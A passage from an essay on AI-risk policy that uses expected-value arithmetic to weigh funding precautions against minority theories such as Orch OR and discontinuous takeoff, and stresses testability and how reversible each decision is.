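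For Orch OR, measuring how long quantum effects last in microtubules would be a better use of money than showing again that they exist, since even a sceptic may already expect them. The theory that cognition is non-computable got a severe test in 2026 at no extra cost, because companies were already building mathematical AI for other reasons. Discontinuous takeoff is the hardest to test in time, since the clearest evidence would be the jump itself. Data on how much algorithms gain from scale, which Davidson has asked companies to publish, would cost less than most precautions and arrive before a jump.

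A test helps only if someone will act differently depending on the result. Before paying for one, a government could write down which result would lead it to adopt the precaution. If no plausible result would, it should spend the money elsewhere.

### Mistakes in both directions

Money spent on a precaution is wasted if the theory behind it is false. With a credence of 5%, that will happen 19 times out of 20. A cheap enough precaution can still be worth buying, but the costs add up. Suppose ten unrelated theories each have a 5% credence, and each, if true, would mean a separate loss of 100. Buying a separate precaution for each theory at 10 apiece would cost 100 in total to prevent an expected loss of 50. A single precaution that worked against all ten dangers would prevent the same expected loss for only 10. Better monitoring of AI incidents might do this, and it could also help with dangers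 from something like the "Unknown Theory X" that Shiller and colleagues left out.

Precautions can also do harm. Slowing AI research to prepare for a jump would delay any medical advances that research might produce. Moving the research into one secret government laboratory might make theft harder, but would leave fewer outsiders to notice mistakes.

The opposite mistake is to drop precautions because a minority theory implies there is no danger. Suppose that on the mainstream view there is a 20% chance of losing 100, and the same precaution would prevent the loss for 10. If the minority theory has a credence of 5%, the expected loss without the precaution is 19, so dropping the precaution makes the expected outcome worse by 9. Dropping it would be justified only if the theory's credence were above 50%.

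A reassuring theory can change the decision at a lower credence if the precaution was barely worth taking without it. If the mainstream view put the chance of the loss at 10.5%, a 5% credence in the reassuring theory would lower it to just below 10%, the point at which the precaution stops being worthwhile. The choice would then matter little, because the two options would have almost the same expected loss.

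Whether a decision can be reversed often matters more than such narrow margins. A government that buys an unnecessary precaution can usually stop paying for it. A company that disbands a safety team may need years to replace it, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Anyone who had cancelled safety work in 2025 because Penrose's theory ruled out great machine mathematicians would have seen the first of the famous proofs in less than a year.
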